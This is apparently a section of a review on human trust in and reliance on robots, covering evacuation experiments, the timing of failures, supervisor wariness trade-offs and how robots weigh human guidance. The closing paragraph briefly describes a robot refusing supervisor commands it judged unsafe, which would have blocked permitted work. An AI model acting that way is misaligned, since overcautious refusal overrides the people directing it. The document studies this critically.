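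Trust ratings can also move in an unexpected direction. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, trust fell after a block of trials without errors and rose after people had experienced failures. In Jiang and colleagues' trial with the Spot robot, the learned alerts increased the area explored and reduced workload but hardly changed trust. Hit rates and correct rejection rates are a better test than trust ratings of whether a display has improved reliance.

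### Following a robot that has just failed

The best-known experiment on over-reliance took place in a building filled with artificial smoke. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided 26 people to a meeting room and performed badly for half of them. Minutes later a smoke alarm went off. The robot, now lit in red and with arms that served as pointers, directed each person to an exit, and all 26 followed it.

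Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that the whole project, including smaller follow-up tests, had 42 volunteers, most of them students. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. When it performed badly, it led people into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. For several people it stopped, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. During the emergency, the robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway people had entered through.

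People still followed the robot after an earlier failure, but this doesn't show that all of them made a mistake. The robot was pointing to an exit, and they could not know which way was safer. In a clearer follow-up test, the robot directed people towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Some still followed, although obvious errors during the emergency did make people question the robot.

The sample was also small. If all 13 people who had just seen the robot perform badly followed it, the true rate among similar people could still be as low as about 80%. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered. People may have known they weren't in real danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow to complete the experiment.

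In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, by contrast, people refused to trust a robot that had made mistakes. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that danger may encourage people to shift responsibility onto the robot. The experiments also differed in many other ways, so danger may not explain the different results.

Remote participants in a later virtual experiment were much less obedient to robots, according to *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021). The robot either led them all the way to the exit or pointed them on to another robot.

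| Situation | Followed a robot that led the way | Followed robots that pointed |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No earlier mistake, crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake and crowd | Under 12% | 3% |

When the robot led the way, its earlier mistake lowered the share of people who followed it by 15 percentage points without a crowd and by at least 33 points with a crowd. People may have been more willing to act on the robot's bad record when they could follow someone else. A remote supervisor with a map and a video feed also has a second source of evidence, and is in no personal danger, so the virtual result may be the better guide to remote supervision.

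Wagner warns, however, that people may behave differently in a real emergency, and that attempts to confirm earlier simulations with physical robots had mixed results. Participants' accounts of what they did also often conflicted with their recorded movements. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) acknowledges that the original work did not test the effects of people's attitudes, the type of emergency or the robot's appearance.

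### Early and late failures

The timing of a robot's failure might affect how people treat it afterwards. In a 2012 experiment by Desai and colleagues, people took a robot through a slalom course and could switch between letting it drive and sharing the driving. The researchers lowered the robot's reliability at different points in the run, which affected people's trust and when and how often they switched modes.

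The review *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* reports two findings from the same team. A preliminary study found that late failures harmed trust more than early ones. *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) measured trust during the run instead of afterwards and found that early failures did more harm.

The way the team measured trust could explain the contradiction. Suppose people rate their trust ten times during a run. Their rating is normally 6, drops to 3 after a failure, and then rises by one point each time until it is back at 6. If the failure comes just before the third rating, the average is 5.4 and the last rating is 6. If it comes just before the tenth, the average is 5.7 and the last rating is 3. A questionnaire at the end would make the late failure look worse, while a total over the whole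 run would make the early one look worse, even though people reacted to both in the same way.

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, raised this objection and tested the question again. They had 40 people with little or no experience of automated driving use a simulated self-driving car on a motorway. They could watch videos but remained responsible for safety. In the last of three 15-minute drives, the car twice swerved strongly towards the next lane for about 20 seconds, near the start for half the drivers and near the end for the others.

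Trust fell by 31% after an early failure and by 35% after a late one, a difference that was not significant. With only 20 people per group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 percentage points in one direction to 19 in the other. The drivers had also already finished two other drives, so even the early failure came after half an hour of experience. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that timing has a large effect, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

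The recovery matters more for supervisors. In the early-failure group, trust began to recover within seconds of the second swerve and returned to its earlier level. People also watched the road more after the failure, then went back to their videos about as much as before. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, 2026) likewise found that successes restored a robot's perceived reliability after a failure.

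This recovery is appropriate if the fault is gone, but a few minutes of good performance are weak evidence that it is. A robot with a loose camera cable may work well on flat ground and fail again on the next slope. After a failure, the supervisor needs to know what went wrong and whether anyone has fixed it.

Drivers responded sensibly to danger they could see. In another drive, Ebinger and colleagues added heavy rain, poor visibility, slight swerves and a threat to half the participants' pay. Drivers spent 27% of their time looking at the videos, down from 42%, and manual takeovers rose from 1.3 to 3.3 per drive. A remote supervisor may get no such warning, because a loose slope can look solid in a small video image.

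### Why more suspicion is a poor general remedy

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 recommendations and 950 are right. The first two supervisors in the table tell good advice from bad equally well, with a sensitivity of 2, but one is warier. The third has better evidence, which raises sensitivity to 3.

| Supervisor | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 22 | 25 |
| Wary | 151 | 8 |
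| Better informed | 22 | 8 |

Making the trusting supervisor wary prevents 17 cases of over-reliance but adds 129 cases of under-reliance. This is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than about 7.6 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. If both errors lead only to a short delay, wariness does more harm than good.

This trade-off gets worse as the robot improves. If 990 of the 1,000 recommendations are right, the same change in attitude prevents only three or four wrong acceptances and adds about 135 unnecessary rejections. The change is then worthwhile only if a wrong acceptance does almost 40 times as much harm as an unnecessary rejection. Telling supervisors to "stay alert" therefore demands more effort as the robot improves and brings less benefit.

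Better evidence avoids this trade-off. In the search experiment, the microphone gave people a reason to reject particular verdicts without making them suspicious of every verdict.

### What the remedies achieve

**Deciding before seeing the advice** should counter anchoring, because people have to look at the evidence first. In the face-matching experiment described earlier, people gave their own answer before they saw the system's, but its wrong answers still made them less accurate. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so deciding first may still have helped.

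In one experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues gave students six seconds with the mission data before the advice appeared. Every mission began this way, so the results can't show whether the early look improved decisions. The early looks added up to 15 minutes over 150 missions. A remote supervisor who needs 13 seconds to grasp each scene would spend almost nine minutes of every hour deciding first on 40 recommendations. It makes more sense to reserve deciding first for decisions that could lose the robot.

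**Feedback on outcomes** did not prevent over-reliance in the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues. After each mission, people learned whether the advice, the adviser's information and their own choice had been correct. They still rejected a smaller share of the better adviser's wrong advice when they could see its working. The feedback may have helped somewhat, but its effect can't be measured because everyone received it.

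In real work, supervisors also see a robot fall when they wrongly leave it alone, but after an unnecessary takeover they see it arrive safely and may conclude that the takeover saved it. Under-reliance can therefore continue for years without any sign of a mistake. After a mission, a simulated replay without the human help, like the one Jiang and colleagues used, could show supervisors which interventions the robot had not needed. The replay would take time from other training but not from the mission.

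The evidence that **practice with failures** affects trust is better than the evidence that it affects decisions. According to Lewis and colleagues, faults do not necessarily reduce trust when people know about them in advance. But people who know about a type of error may still miss it. Gegoff and colleagues told participants how their adviser could go wrong, and those with the better adviser still accepted about a third of its wrong recommendations. Practice would probably need to show supervisors what a failure looks like on their own screens and how much time they have to respond.

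**Showing past accuracy** could help because people are poor at tracking it themselves. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (Bruder and Welch, 2024) studied how well people notice changes in a robot's reliability, using a simulated robot arm in virtual reality. Poor early performance may also make people reluctant to rely on a robot. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* predicted that trust would fall even among people whose automation was improving.

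A single average can mislead a supervisor. Suppose a robot is right 99% of the time on flat ground and 60% of the time on debris, and makes nine out of ten decisions on flat ground. It is then right about 95% of the time overall. A supervisor who relies on that figure will trust the robot far too much on debris and slightly too little on flat ground. Separate figures for each kind of ground take only a moment longer to read, but the figure for debris may be based on very few attempts.

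**Adapting the display to the person** has not yet shown a clear benefit. Letting students choose how much reasoning to see did not make them more accurate. The learned alerts in the Spot trial are more promising, but everyone saw the same kind of alert. Only the timing of requests adapted, based on the robot's situation and recent history. A display could give novices a suggested waypoint and show experts only the blocked gap, but the Spot trial did not test this.

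### Professionals who rarely see a failure

Most of these findings come from people who saw frequent failures and had little at stake. Gegoff and colleagues tested students and other novices for two and a half hours, with an adviser that was unreliable in at least one mission in ten. In the search experiment by Wang and colleagues, the faulty robot was wrong about one time in six. Most of the evacuees met their robot only once.

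A professional might supervise a robot that makes one serious mistake in 1,000 decisions. At 50 decisions a shift, that is one mistake every 20 shifts. Almost 90% of laboratory sessions with 120 decisions would contain no mistakes. Gegoff and colleagues could observe at most 12 mistakes per person with their better adviser. To observe that many with this robot, researchers would need to follow each supervisor for 240 shifts.

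Professionals may do better than students because they know the robot, have training and are accountable for the outcome, but they can still rely on automation too much or too little. Lewis and colleagues cite skilled specialists who trusted diagnostic software too much, and many reports in which pilots blamed their failure to monitor on excessive trust in systems such as the autopilot. They also describe operators who disabled automation that their employer required them to use. These reports don't show how often professionals make either error, because ordinary shifts go unreported.

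If people check less as failures become rarer, professionals who supervise very reliable robots might miss a larger share of failures than the students did. The experiments can't show whether checking levels off or almost stops. Researchers could stage failures in a simulator to measure how well supervisors respond, but people who expect a test may be more alert than they are at work.

### When the robot relies on the human

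A robot can also rely too much on a person, by acting on poor guidance. Examples include the waypoints that sent a simulated robot into a narrow tunnel and the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin. Jiang and colleagues describe earlier methods in which a robot estimates how much to trust a person's feedback, weighs advice by how well past advice worked, or learns when to reject it.

To weigh an answer, the robot needs its own estimate and the person's record on similar questions. Suppose its estimate gives an 80% chance that a passage is blocked, and the supervisor answers "clear". If supervisors are right 90% of the time on such questions, the chance that the passage is blocked falls to 31%. If they are right only 70% of the time, it falls to 63%. (Both figures assume that the supervisor's mistakes are unrelated to the robot's.)

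Whether the robot should go ahead depends on the losses. If entering a blocked passage loses 100 points and a detour loses 20, the robot should take the detour even after the more reliable supervisor answers "clear". But it could ask again before deciding. If a second, independent answer is also "clear", the risk falls to about 5% and the robot should go. Otherwise it should take the detour. Asking again reduces the average loss from 20 points to 10, so it is worthwhile if the time and attention it takes are worth less than 10 points.

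A second look at the same blurred picture would add little, so the query should include the reason for doubt, such as "The laser detects a solid object two metres ahead. Is the passage still clear?" The supervisor could then ask for a new picture or recognise the object as a cloud of dust.

It may be even better for the robot not to ask for help when it doesn't need it. Jiang and colleagues tested parts of their alert policy separately in simulation. With novice-like help, the robot explored about 5 square metres more when the network was trained to predict how useful the help would be, about 17 more when it was trained to predict how well the robot would do alone, and 18 more when it was trained to predict both. With expert-like help, the two predictions contributed more equally.

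A robot can also question commands too often. If Team MARBLE's robots had refused every command that their cautious planner classified as unsafe, the supervisor could not have driven one through the narrow cave corridor.
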